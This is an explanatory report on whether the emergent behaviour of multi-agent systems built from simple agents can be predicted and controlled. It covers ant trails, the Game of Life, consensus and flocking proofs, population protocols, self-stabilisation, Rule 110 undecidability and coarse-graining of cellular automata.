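# Whether emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems of simple components stays comprehensible and controllable

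## What are simple agents, and what would it mean to understand and control them as a group?

A multi-agent system is a collection of units, each of which acts on what it can sense nearby. Examples include ant colonies, bird flocks, road traffic, and many computer networks and markets. In the simplest of these systems, every unit follows the same short rule, yet the group does things that the rule doesn't describe. An ant colony finds short routes to food, a flock turns together, and a motorway jams. Biologists and physicists study such systems to explain them, and engineers would like to build machines that work the same way. Anyone who builds or depends on such a system will want to know whether people can predict, explain and change what the group does.

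### How ants build short paths

Foraging ants are the standard example. Parunak (1997), in *Go to the Ant*, a paper on what software engineers could borrow from animals, gives five rules for each ant:

1. Avoid obstacles.
2. Wander at random, but lean towards any pheromone (a scent marker) nearby. Where there is no scent, every direction is equally likely.
3. While carrying food, drop pheromone at a constant rate.
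4. On reaching food without a load, pick some up.
5. On reaching the nest with food, put it down.

At first there is no scent and the ants spread out aimlessly. Many find nothing, and some starve or fall to predators. But a random walk sooner or later passes close to every point in the area, so if food lies near enough and there are enough ants, one of them will bump into it. That ant picks up a piece and from then on leaves scent behind it. It does not know the way home. It wanders until it happens on the nest, and now a trail joins the nest to the food. (In some versions of the simulation a beacon at the nest guides the ant back. Paths then form sooner, with the same result.)

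The first trail is crooked. Ants leaving the nest run into it and tend to follow it, and those that reach the food lay more pheromone on their way back. The pheromone only biases their random steps, so an ant may stray off at a bend and rejoin the trail further along, cutting the corner. Trails have some width, so neighbouring ones can merge, and the merged trail grows straighter with use. The pheromone also evaporates. Ants that find a food source exhausted lay no pheromone, so the trail to it fades, as does the trail of an ant that never got home. Although no ant measures a distance or compares two routes, the surviving network is, according to Parunak, a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the points with the least total length.

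Real ants may not follow these five rules. Parunak calls the method suggestive rather than conclusive, because other rules might produce the same paths and judging whether simulated trails look like real ones is subjective. But a loose resemblance is often enough for someone building an artificial system.

An *agent* is a unit with its own state that senses part of its surroundings and acts. It keeps running without a central program calling it, unlike a subroutine in ordinary software. The ants in the example are *simple, fixed agents* because they have little memory and follow a short rule that does not change through learning. A foraging ant only has to keep track of whether it is carrying food. The wasps in Parunak's model are a borderline case because they learn a little. Each wasp becomes readier to forage after it responds to the brood's demand and less ready after it does not.

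The *environment* is everything the agents sense and act on. In Parunak's scheme it is active, with a state (how much scent lies where) and a process of its own (evaporation), and the ants affect one another only through it. Evaporation is not among the ants' five rules, but without it, ants following those rules would keep going to places where the food ran out long ago.

### Emergence, and the need to simulate

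The path network is *emergent behaviour*, a pattern of the whole group that arises from interaction between agents and appears in no single agent's rule. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) point out in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* that the path also steers the ants that made it.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Many people would also require an emergent pattern to be surprising, but on McKenzie's reading of the literature, nobody has established that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Calling a pattern "emergent" therefore leaves open whether anyone can predict it.

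Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, ties the two together more closely. The paper considers systems of small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step to see whether the state appears. In weak emergence, everything that happens comes from the parts. The word "weak" distinguishes it from an older idea, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic", that wholes have causal powers their parts cannot account for.

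Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A square block of four live cells never changes, because each of the four has three live neighbours and no cell outside has more than two. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, sets off widespread activity, producing debris and small patterns called gliders that travel away across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

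The block and the R pentomino obey the same rule, so weak emergence is a property of a particular pattern from a particular starting state. The same system can have some features that people can work out by hand and others that they can't.

The definition has a weakness, which Bedau admits, in that there is usually no proof that simulation is the only way to find the outcome. The claim about the R pentomino rests on nobody having found a shortcut. A process is called computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, meaning no method that finds its outcome with much less work than running it. Another objection, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* traces to Wilson (2013), is that "derivable only by simulation" describes our knowledge rather than the world. Bedau had argued that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. The dispute matters less to a person in charge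 of a real system than to philosophers, because that person can't use a shortcut nobody has found.

The ants' paths seem to fit Bedau's definition. Parunak remarks that the shape of the network is not obvious from the rules and appears when the simulation runs. But we can tell without a simulation that every trail leads to a place where there was food, because only ants with food lay scent and they can get food only at a source.

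### What "predictable" can mean

"Predictable" can mean that one can forecast the exact state of every agent in a group, though hardly anyone needs such a forecast. A computer can make one for the Game of Life, given the starting grid, but not for the ants, because it would have to know every random turn in advance.

A forecast of an aggregate, such as an average or a total, is usually more useful than a forecast of individual agents. Resnick's *Decentralized Modeling and Decentralized Thinking* describes a model that a high-school student called Benjamin built in StarLogo, software that Resnick designed at the MIT Media Laboratory for programming thousands of simple creatures at once. The creatures, called "turtles", wandered at random and ate whatever food they bumped into. Each step used energy. A turtle with none left died, and one with plenty split in two. When each patch of ground had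 a 1 in 1000 chance of growing food at every step, the population swung up and down and then settled between 130 and 160. At 1 in 2000 it settled at about 75. Benjamin worked out why without following any individual turtle. At a certain density of food, turtles hover between dying and multiplying. The population adjusts until the food reaches that density, so half as much food growth supports half as many turtles.

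The outcome does depend on the number of turtles at the start, however. Benjamin first tried the slower growth with 1000 turtles. They ate all the food, and every one of them died. The population of 75 appeared only when he started again with a single turtle.

Another kind of prediction is a guarantee that something will never happen, whatever the details. Another student, Callie, worked with Resnick on termites that gather wood chips. A termite without a chip picks up any chip it bumps into, and a termite with a chip puts it down when it bumps into another. Both of them doubted that this would work, since termites would keep taking chips from finished piles. *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* explains why it had to work. Termites drop chips only where there are chips already, so no new pile can start and the number of piles can only fall. With 1000 termites and 2000 chips, there were about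 100 piles after 2000 steps and 34 after 20,000. Chance determines which piles survive and how long the rest take to disappear.

Other forecasts come only from simulation, as with the R pentomino. Bedau concedes that some would refuse to call this prediction. In practice, a simulation gives warning only if it runs faster than the real system and starts from the same state, and where chance plays a part, a single run shows only one possible history. Many runs together can give a probability. For example, one can run the Game of Life from a large number of random starting grids and measure how often a glider soon appears. This gives a usable forecast of the aggregate but doesn't explain it.

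In this report, a group is *comprehensible* when people can predict and explain its relevant behaviour from a proof or from a macro-level description, which uses only a few aggregate quantities. Benjamin's turtles meet this definition, within limits, and so do Callie's piles. The R pentomino does not, because although anyone can run it, the derivation can be too detailed for anyone to survey, as Bedau says of simulations in general. Which behaviour is relevant depends on what someone wants to know. A traffic engineer, for example, wants to know how many cars get through in an hour and can ignore which driver is late.

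### Leaders that are not there

Intuition is a poor guide to how such groups behave. Two of the dozen or so high-school students who worked in Resnick's laboratory modelled traffic on a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the speed limit. Cars also slowed for a police radar trap, and a jam formed behind it. The students then removed the trap. One of them predicted that the cars would spread out evenly and travel at a constant speed, and the other students Resnick asked expected much the same. But jams still formed, and they moved backwards along the road while every car in them drove forwards.

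One student, Frank, had seen no reason for trouble "since there was nothing there". Fadhil suspected the cars' different starting speeds, but jams still formed when all the starting speeds were equal. They formed because the cars started at random positions and were unevenly spaced. A car too close to the one in front braked, and the car behind it then braked too. When the students spaced the cars evenly, the jams stopped.

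Resnick calls the habit behind these predictions the *centralized mindset*. When people see a pattern, they assume either that a leader arranged it or that something already in the surroundings, such as an accident or a broken bridge, triggered it. When Frank and a partner modelled ants that pile up their dead, Frank first proposed a chemical to mark the spot, then a leader ant to tell the others where to go.

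The study cannot show how common the mistake is, because it had only a dozen teenage volunteers and the researcher sat beside them suggesting projects. The history of biology suggests that scientists make it too. Biologists long believed that special "pacemaker" cells caused slime-mould cells to gather into clusters. In 1970 Keller and Segel showed how identical cells could do this without a pacemaker, but other researchers went on assuming one for the next decade. The assumption is often right, as with rows of corn in a field, which somebody did plant. Where it is wrong, people look for a culprit to remove or a leader to persuade when neither exists.

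### Control of the parts and control of the whole

Ari and Fadhil had complete control of every car, since they wrote the rule and set the speeds and starting positions, but they still got a jam that they had not specified. Their remedy was perfect spacing and a simultaneous start, which they knew were impossible on a real road. De Wolf and Holvoet write more generally that in an emergent system "the actions of the parts are controllable", while the whole is not directly controllable.

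Indirect control of the whole can still be quite effective. Resnick reports that the New York City Port Authority stopped some cars before they entered the Holland Tunnel, which raised the flow of traffic through it by 6 per cent without anyone telling the drivers inside how to drive. Similarly, the rate of food growth determined the number of Benjamin's turtles without commands to any of them.

A group is *controllable* if the interventions available to people can reliably bring it to a chosen range of behaviour or keep it there. Understanding a group does not guarantee that people can control it. Fadhil understood why jams form but had no way to prevent one on his way home.

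### Distributed is not the same as decentralised

The terms *distributed* and *decentralised* are often confused. A system is distributed if its work happens in many separate parts, and decentralised if no single party or component has authority over the whole. Some systems are both, some are only one, and some are neither. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identity, describes the difference as one of place versus control.

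The old company computer room, as Parunak describes it, was neither distributed nor decentralised, because all the computing happened at one site under one staff. A large cloud provider is distributed but centralised. Nottingham observes in *RFC 9518*, a document on Internet standards, that such firms build in a great deal of redundancy but generally run everything through a unified control system and a single body of code. The Internet, as a network of networks, is both distributed and decentralised, since its operators deal with one another as peers. A system can also be decentralised but not distributed. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) gives the example of cryptocurrency nodes on the same host machine. No one participant commands the others, although the machine's owner could presumably switch them all off.

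*SoK* (2018), a survey of ledgers for voting, cites a different definition, in which a decentralised system is one kind of distributed system, so a system cannot be decentralised without being distributed. The choice of definition is partly a matter of taste, but keeping place and control separate stops people from presenting a large number of machines as evidence that power is widely shared.

A group with no leader may still have an owner. None of Callie's termites directed the others, but Callie could rewrite the rule for all of them or stop the program. A company that owned a fleet of leaderless robots would be in the same position as Callie. Each robot would decide locally what to do next, using a rule the company chose for all of them.

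## When can the behaviour of the group be worked out from the rules?

The two-sentence argument about Callie's termites applies to any number of termites. Mathematicians and computer scientists have found similar arguments for whole families of rules. The best known concern agents that average with their neighbours, large populations that mix freely, tiny machines that meet in pairs, and networks that recover from faults. With each of these arguments, people can work out what a group will do without a simulation, as long as certain conditions hold.

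### Averaging with neighbours

Suppose three agents stand in a line and hold the numbers 0, 0 and 90. At each step, every agent replaces its number with the mean of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. The end agents average two numbers and the middle agent averages three.

| Step | Left | Middle | Right | Gap between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
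| 2 | 15 | 25 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 25.8 | 31.25 | 11.25 |

The gap between the two ends halves at each step because each end averages its own number with the same middle number. After ten steps the gap is below 0.1.

The value the three agents settle on can be worked out from a weighted total, which is twice the left number plus three times the middle one plus twice the right one. This total is 180 at the start, and the averaging step never changes it. Once all three agents hold the same number v, the total is 7v, so v is 180/7, or about 25.7. The plain mean of the starting numbers is 30. The group settles lower because the middle agent, which started at 0, has more neighbours and therefore more weight. If the 90 had started in the middle, the group would have settled at 270/7, or about 38.6.

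Flocks are harder to analyse because each agent's neighbours change. In 1995 Vicsek and colleagues simulated points that all move at the same speed, each repeatedly taking the average heading of itself and every other point within a fixed radius. The points ended up moving in the same direction without a leader. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) explained why in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*. Agents are "linked together" across a stretch of time if lines between all pairs that were neighbours at any moment in it would connect the whole group. They proved that all headings converge to a common one if time divides into successive stretches of bounded length and the agents are linked together across each of them, even if the whole group is never connected at any single moment.

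The reason is much the same as for three agents. After enough linked stretches, every agent's heading contains some share of every other agent's earlier heading. A finite group has only finitely many possible patterns of contact in a stretch of bounded length, so this share can't become arbitrarily small. The gap between the highest and lowest headings therefore shrinks by at least a fixed fraction. A later paper, *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules*, removed the bound on length. The agents still reach a common heading if, from any time onward, the remaining contacts together link the whole group.

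We cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular flock will stay linked. The agents' headings determine where they go and therefore who their neighbours are, and those neighbours in turn affect their headings. Jadbabaie and colleagues left this loop out and took the sequence of contacts as given. They also ignored the random noise in Vicsek's model. They expected widely scattered agents with a short radius to split into groups with different headings. Averaging the angles can also produce the wrong heading. The mean of 1° and 359° is 180°, so two agents heading almost due north could both turn south.

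*The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (Chazelle, 2009) restores the birds' positions to the model. Each bird averages its velocity with those of all birds within a fixed distance, and a small correction stops pairs from repeatedly gaining and losing contact. The birds always settle, though perhaps as several flocks. The flocks eventually stop splitting, and from then on each bird's direction hardly changes, but two flocks on almost parallel courses may still merge much later. The wait for the last merger can exceed a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows with the logarithm of the number of birds. For 64 birds the formula gives a tower of five twos, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, although Chazelle proves the result only for large groups. Chazelle adds that the bounds have no bearing on real birds, but they do show that a proof that a group will settle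 may be useless for predicting when.

### Large populations that mix

In a population of thousands, people usually care about shares, such as the fraction of a town that is infected. Under some conditions, these shares follow a simple equation, called a *mean-field limit*, even though every individual event is random.

A standard example is an infection that people can catch again after they recover. Let x be the infected share of a population of N people who meet at random. Suppose an infected person would infect two others a week if everyone else were healthy, and recovers after a week on average. The town then has 2Nx(1 − x) new infections and Nx recoveries a week. Each event moves the share by 1/N, so N cancels out:

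dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) − x

If 10 per cent of people have the infection, the infected share at first grows by 8 percentage points a week. It levels off at 50 per cent, where new infections and recoveries balance.

Chance matters less as the town grows. The number of events in a week is proportional to N, and its random variation is of the order of √N. Since each event moves the share by 1/N, the random error in the share is of the order of √N/N, or 1/√N. Kurtz first proved in 1970 that random processes of this type converge to the solution of a differential equation. *A simple and general proof for the convergence of Markov processes* (Armbruster, 2016) gives a proof that needs little more than undergraduate calculus.

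The size of the error is easiest to see when agents don't interact. If each of N agents independently chooses "yes" with probability one half, the share of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

If the agents all copy one coin toss, the share is either 0 or 1, and adding agents doesn't help. Much weaker links also do damage. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The standard deviation of the share becomes

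½ √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

With ρ = 0.01, a group of 10,000 has an error of 5 points, the same as 100 independent agents, and a larger group would not have a noticeably smaller error. People in the infection model affect one another only through the overall share. One person's effect on another is of the order of 1/N, so the correlations fade as the town grows. A shock that hits everyone at once, such as a cold week that drives the whole town indoors, would cause correlations that do not fade with the town's size.

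The simple equation can also fail when contact is sparse. If each person meets only the same few others, an infected person's contacts include whoever infected them, so x no longer determines how fast the infection spreads. *Mean field limit of local density-dependent Markov processes on weighted Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2020) notes this failure for some epidemics on sparse networks, and proves that the equation holds on random networks that are dense enough.

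The guarantee also covers only a limited period. Armbruster's bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the period, so a longer forecast may need a much larger population. In the infection example, half the town stays infected for ever according to the equation, but in a finite town the infection will eventually die out, because there is always a small chance that everyone recovers before passing it on, and after that it can't return. In a large town this may take an extremely long time. *Mean-field analysis of load balancing principles in large scale systems* (2023) gives a separate theorem for the long run, with extra conditions.

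### Tiny machines that meet in pairs

Some questions need an exact answer rather than an approximate share. In *Computation in networks of passively mobile finite-state sensors*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2006) imagine a flock in which every bird carries a cheap sensor, and ask whether at least five birds have a fever. Each sensor has a few bits of memory and no identity, and can communicate only with another sensor that happens to come close. Its counter starts at 1 if its bird has a fever and at 0 if not. When two sensors meet, one takes the sum of the two counters and the other resets to 0. If the sum reaches five, both enter an alert state, which spreads to every sensor they meet.

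This is a *population protocol*, a rule for identical agents that have a fixed, finite set of states and change state only when two of them meet. A similar rule can take a majority vote. Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, use a version with four states. Agents start as A or B, according to their vote, and may later become a or b. An agent in state A or a gives the answer "A", and one in state B or b gives the answer "B". The rules are:

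- A and B become a and b.
- A and b become A and a.
- B and a become B and b.
- b and a become b and b.

All other meetings change nothing. Here is one possible run with three votes for A and two for B.

| Meeting | States afterwards | Answers "A" to "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A A A B B | 3 to 2 |
| A meets B | A A B a b | 3 to 2 |
| B meets a | A A B b b | 2 to 3 |
| A meets B | A a b b b | 2 to 3 |
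| b meets a | A b b b b | 1 to 4 |
| A meets each b in turn | A a a a a | 5 to 0 |

Capital letters disappear only in pairs, one A with one B, so there is always one more A than B. An A must therefore survive, and once the Bs have gone nothing can remove it. The number of b's may rise for a while, but at some point the A will convert all of them in a row, after which no meeting changes anything. This requires the meetings to be *fair*, meaning that if a situation keeps recurring forever, so does every situation that one meeting could turn it into. Random meetings are fair with probability 1.

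The last rule settles ties in favour of B, but it makes the protocol very slow when A wins narrowly. If pairs meet at random, the group takes 85 meetings on average to get from A b b b b, the fourth result after the start in the table, to the end. In a vote of six to five, the corresponding average, from one A and ten b's, is about 7 million meetings. Without the last rule, these averages are 21 and 161, but the group cannot settle a tie. *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021) notes that adding two states can solve that problem. Exact majority votes with a fixed number of states are still slow in general, according to *An Almost Tight Lower Bound for Plurality Consensus with Undecided State Dynamics* (2025), though the four-state rule is fast when one side has a large lead.

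No agent can tell when the vote is over. After the fourth meeting in the table, four of the five agents gave the wrong answer, and nothing in their memories showed that it could still change. This problem is general, because an agent can't know whether there are others it has yet to hear from. In this case, an observer who can count the agents in each state can tell, because the vote is over once no possible meeting would change anything.

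What else can such agents compute? If any two of them can meet, the answer is exactly the *semilinear predicates*. A predicate here is a yes-or-no question about how many agents start in each state. Call these numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The basic questions come in two forms:

- a threshold, which asks whether a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … is less than b
- a remainder, which asks whether a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … leaves the same remainder as b when divided by m

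The a's, b and m are fixed whole numbers. A semilinear predicate is any combination of such questions using "and", "or" and "not". "At least five", "more A than B" and "an even number" all qualify. "At least 5 per cent of the flock has a fever" also qualifies, because it means that 19 times the number of feverish birds is at least the number of healthy ones. "Is the number of birds a perfect square?" does not qualify, because the answers to a semilinear question about a single number eventually repeat at regular intervals, whereas the gaps between squares keep growing.

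The 2006 paper showed that agents can compute all of these predicates. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues proved in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols* that the agents can compute no others, assuming fair meetings and no faults. So even before anyone designs a rule, we know which predicates such a rule could compute.

Esparza (2021) reports in *Population Protocols* that the first design of a protocol is hardly ever correct. A computer can check one starting group by listing every situation it could reach, but a correct protocol has to work for infinitely many starting groups. Esparza and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide whether a protocol computes a given predicate, but in the worst case its running time grows faster than an exponential tower of twos whose height is the size of the protocol.

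Designers can avoid the worst case by accepting some restrictions. Blondin and colleagues defined a class of protocols whose rules fall into layers, where steps in a later layer never restart an earlier one. The protocols must also meet a further condition on reaching agreement. Protocols in this class can still compute every semilinear predicate, and the class includes the four-state vote. The team's software took less than a second to prove that protocols with up to 20 states always reach a common answer for every possible starting group. It took less than an hour for a protocol with 70 states and 2500 transitions. However, many protocols designed to be fast or to use few states fall outside the class.

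### Recovery from any starting state

The fever count goes wrong if the sensors start in the wrong state. If a glitch puts one of them on alert, the alert spreads to the whole flock and nothing ever cancels it. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked for systems that reach correct behaviour from any starting state and stay correct afterwards. At the time, nobody knew whether a non-trivial system could do this when each machine sees only its neighbours.

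Dijkstra gave three examples of self-stabilising systems. In the simplest, machines numbered 0 to N form a ring, and each holds one of K values, with K greater than N. If machine 0 has the same value as its left-hand neighbour, machine N, it may add 1 to its value, going back to 0 after K − 1. Any other machine may copy its left-hand neighbour's value if the two values differ. Dijkstra calls the right to move a *privilege*. The system is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine has a privilege. That privilege could then serve, for example, as permission to use a shared printer. Machines move one at a time, in an order that nobody controls.

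Take four machines with four possible values, starting from a state in which all of them have a privilege.

| Move | Values of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 2 1 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0 2 1 1 | 1, 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0 2 2 1 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0 2 2 2 | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies | 0 0 2 2 | 2 |

From here a single privilege travels round the ring for ever.

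At least one machine can always move, because if machines 1 to N all match their left-hand neighbours, every value in the ring is the same and machine 0 can move. The others can't keep copying for ever without a move by machine 0, so machine 0 keeps counting upwards. The other N machines hold at most N different values, and there are more than N possible values, so machine 0 eventually reaches one that no other machine holds. It can't move again until that value has passed all the way round the ring. By then every machine holds the same value, and only machine 0 can move.

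Machine 0 follows a different rule from the rest. Dijkstra says the crucial discovery was that the machines in a ring could not all be identical. So even without a central controller, a designer may have to give one part a special role.

### What the proofs need

Most of these arguments depend on a quantity that no local step can move in the wrong direction. The gap in the averaging example only shrinks, and the lead among the capital letters never changes. Finding such a quantity requires knowing the rule and being sure that the agents follow it. The exact arrangement of the agents must also have little effect, or an effect that can be tracked. In a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, moving a single cell can change everything that follows. Agents that average using out-of-date information can overshoot, because they correct a difference that no longer exists.

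Voters that lose contact with each other can reach wrong answers that look final. Suppose the five voters split up, with two A's in one place and an A and two B's in the other. The pair answers "A". The other three end up as one B and two b's, and answer "B". If the groups meet again, the remaining capitals are two A's and one B, so the vote still reaches the correct answer, "A".

When a sensor fails permanently, whatever it has stored is lost. Suppose eight birds have a fever and their counts have collected in two sensors, four in each. If one of those sensors breaks, the rest can never count past four, although seven working sensors started with a count of 1. *Monadic Presburger Predicates have Robust Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer rule called Tower, which has k levels for a threshold of k. All the agents being counted start on level 1. When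 two meet on the same level below the top, one of them moves up a level, and an agent that reaches the top brings every agent it meets up to the top. If at least k of these agents survive, two of them must share a level until one reaches the top, so the group gets the right answer no matter which others fail or when. Robustness needs more memory, because a robust protocol for "at least k" needs k states, whereas for some very large thresholds an ordinary one needs only about log log k. Nobody yet knows whether every semilinear predicate has a robust protocol.

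A dishonest agent can do more harm than a broken one. If the agent that starts at 90 in the averaging example never changes its number, the other two end up at 90 instead of 25.7. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved the same for flocks, where one agent that keeps a fixed heading makes all the others adopt it, provided they stay linked to it often enough. They call this agent a leader, but the same mathematics applies to an intruder. In the fever count, one sensor that falsely reports an alert is enough to make the group's answer wrong. Czerner and colleagues cite work by Guerraoui and Ruppert that tolerates a fixed number of dishonest agents, but only by giving each agent a unique identity, which the basic model rules out. Dijkstra's ring recovers from any corrupted memory, but not from a machine that stops for good, because the privilege gets stuck there.

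It is harder to say whether the group's behaviour can be worked out when agents learn, because learning takes many forms. If agents learn by a fixed rule, as Parunak's wasps do when they become readier to forage, what they have learned can be treated as part of their state. The mean-field argument may then still work, although the number of states grows quickly (ten yes-or-no memories multiply it by 1024). Averaging can also still work if the weights change somewhat. In Chazelle's model, birds can change how much weight they give their neighbours, within limits, whenever the network changes. But an agent that discovers it can gain by keeping its own number will stop averaging, and the group will then move towards that number. Agents that learn from the same experience may also make the same mistakes, and adding more of them will not average those mistakes out.

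## When do simple rules defeat prediction, and does a coarser view restore it?

When agents average their values, the gap between them can only shrink, so we can predict where they end up. Other rules are just as short but lack a property like this that makes prediction possible. For some of them, mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about the system's future. Most of this work concerns *cellular automata*, grids of cells that all update at once by the same rule. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional example.

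### A row of cells that can run any program

The simplest cellular automata are single rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255.

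Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay as they are. A single 1 grows leftwards, step by step, into 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001 and 1110011. Over many more steps, small patterns form, travel along the row against a regular background, and collide.

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that such collisions could carry out any computation. Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* by finding a way to turn any Turing machine, together with its tape, into a starting row for Rule 110. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions, and with enough time it can run any program.

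The translation uses a *cyclic tag system* as an intermediate step. This system has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings. At each step it deletes the first letter of the string and, if that letter was a Y, adds the current list entry to the end of the string. Either way, it then moves to the next entry, returning to the top when the list runs out. With a suitable list, this procedure can imitate any Turing machine. In the Rule 110 version, moving patterns in the middle of the row represent the Ys and Ns, and patterns that repeat forever to the right represent the list.

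A system is *universal* if it can imitate every Turing machine. Rule 110 and the Game of Life are both universal. Both need a carefully prepared starting state to carry out the computation, and Cook's construction for Rule 110 also needs repeating patterns that extend infinitely on both sides.

### Questions that no method can answer

Universality limits prediction because of a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a checker program could always tell whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of a program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if it ran for ever and run for ever if it stopped. That is impossible, so there is no such checker. Whether a program stops is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that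 no single method gives the right answer in every case.

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a recipe for starting rows in which the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the encoded Turing machine stops. A method that could always predict whether the sequence will appear could therefore also determine whether any program stops. *Emergence Explained* applies the same reasoning to whether a Life pattern ever settles down, and *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes a similar proof for whether a pattern's population ever dies out.

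These results are about starting patterns in general, and many individual patterns are easy to predict, such as the square block that never changes. The results also need unlimited space. A finite board has only finitely many arrangements, so the game must eventually repeat, and *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that running it until it does answers the question. But a 10 by 10 board has about 10³⁰ arrangements, and going through them all at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

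Universality doesn't rule out general theorems about the long run either. *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies the arrangements of an infinite Life board that can still occur after any number of steps. It shows that two finite patterns, one a quarter-turn of the other, can each occur in such an arrangement but never in the same one, however far apart they are. In the proof, each pattern requires earlier generations to contain a straight lane of cells, which gets longer the further back one goes. One lane is vertical and the other horizontal, so they would cross far enough back, and the same cell would need two different values.

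### Undecidable, irreducible or merely slow

Undecidable questions are open-ended, such as "will this sequence ever appear?" We can always answer a question about a fixed time by running the automaton until then. The value of a cell after t steps depends on 2t + 1 starting cells, and computing it step by step takes t² updates. For 1000 steps that is a million updates, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

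With some rules, we can predict a later state without computing every step before it. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now, so after t steps it is 1 only if all 2t + 1 cells centred on it started as 1. Wolfram suggested that most rules with complicated behaviour have no such shortcut, and called them *computationally irreducible*.

Computational irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Under the simple definition, a process is irreducible if one must go through every earlier step to find a later state. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that this definition fails if someone can reach the answer through steps that differ slightly from the real ones. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) offer a stricter definition that allows for such near-copies. They prove that if a process meets this definition,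 its nth state cannot be computed faster than by simulating it. Showing that a particular rule is irreducible remains difficult.

There is good evidence that no drastic shortcut exists for predicting Rule 110. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) shows that predicting t steps of it is *P-complete*. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P-complete problems are the problems in P that seem hardest to speed up by dividing the work among many processors, since a drastic speed-up for one of them would give a drastic speed-up for all of P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved that it isn't. Even if they are right, Rule 110 might still have a modest shortcut.

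For people who run real systems, the main obstacle to prediction is usually time rather than undecidability. Their systems are finite and they want forecasts for a limited period, such as the next week, but without a shortcut a simulation may not finish soon enough.

### Projecting before or after running

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that hardly anyone needs the value of every cell. A physicist who studies a gas, for example, wants its pressure, not the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for *coarse-grainings*, which replace detailed states with fewer, broader ones that follow their own rule.

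The method, which they describe more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, divides the row into blocks of N cells. A *projection* P turns each block into one coarse cell. If f is the original rule and g is a rule for the coarse cells, the two must satisfy

P(f applied N times to the row) = g(P(row))

for every possible starting row. In words, running the original for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If this holds once, it holds for any number of coarse steps. Anyone who wants only the coarse information can then discard the details at the start.

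In a coarser view of Rule 128, for example, each block of two cells becomes one coarse cell, which is 1 only if both cells in the block are 1. The following row has 0s on either side.

| | Run, then project | Project, then run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 11 11 11 11 10 00 | 00 11 11 11 11 10 00 |
| Next | one step: 00 01 11 11 11 00 00 | projected: 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Next | second step: 00 00 11 11 10 00 00 | one coarse step: 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
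| Last | projected: 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | |

The coarse rule in the right-hand column is Rule 128 itself. We can see why this always works by numbering the cells in three neighbouring blocks from 1 to 6. After two steps, cell 3 is 1 only if cells 1 to 5 all started as 1, and cell 4 is 1 only if cells 2 to 6 did. The middle block is therefore 11 only if all six cells started as 1, so that all three coarse cells were 1.

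Most projections fail, including one that sets a coarse cell to 1 whenever its block contains at least one 1. The rows 11 11 11 and 10 11 11 both project to 1 1 1. But after two steps the middle block is 11 in one case and 00 in the other, so no coarse rule can give both results from the same coarse cells.

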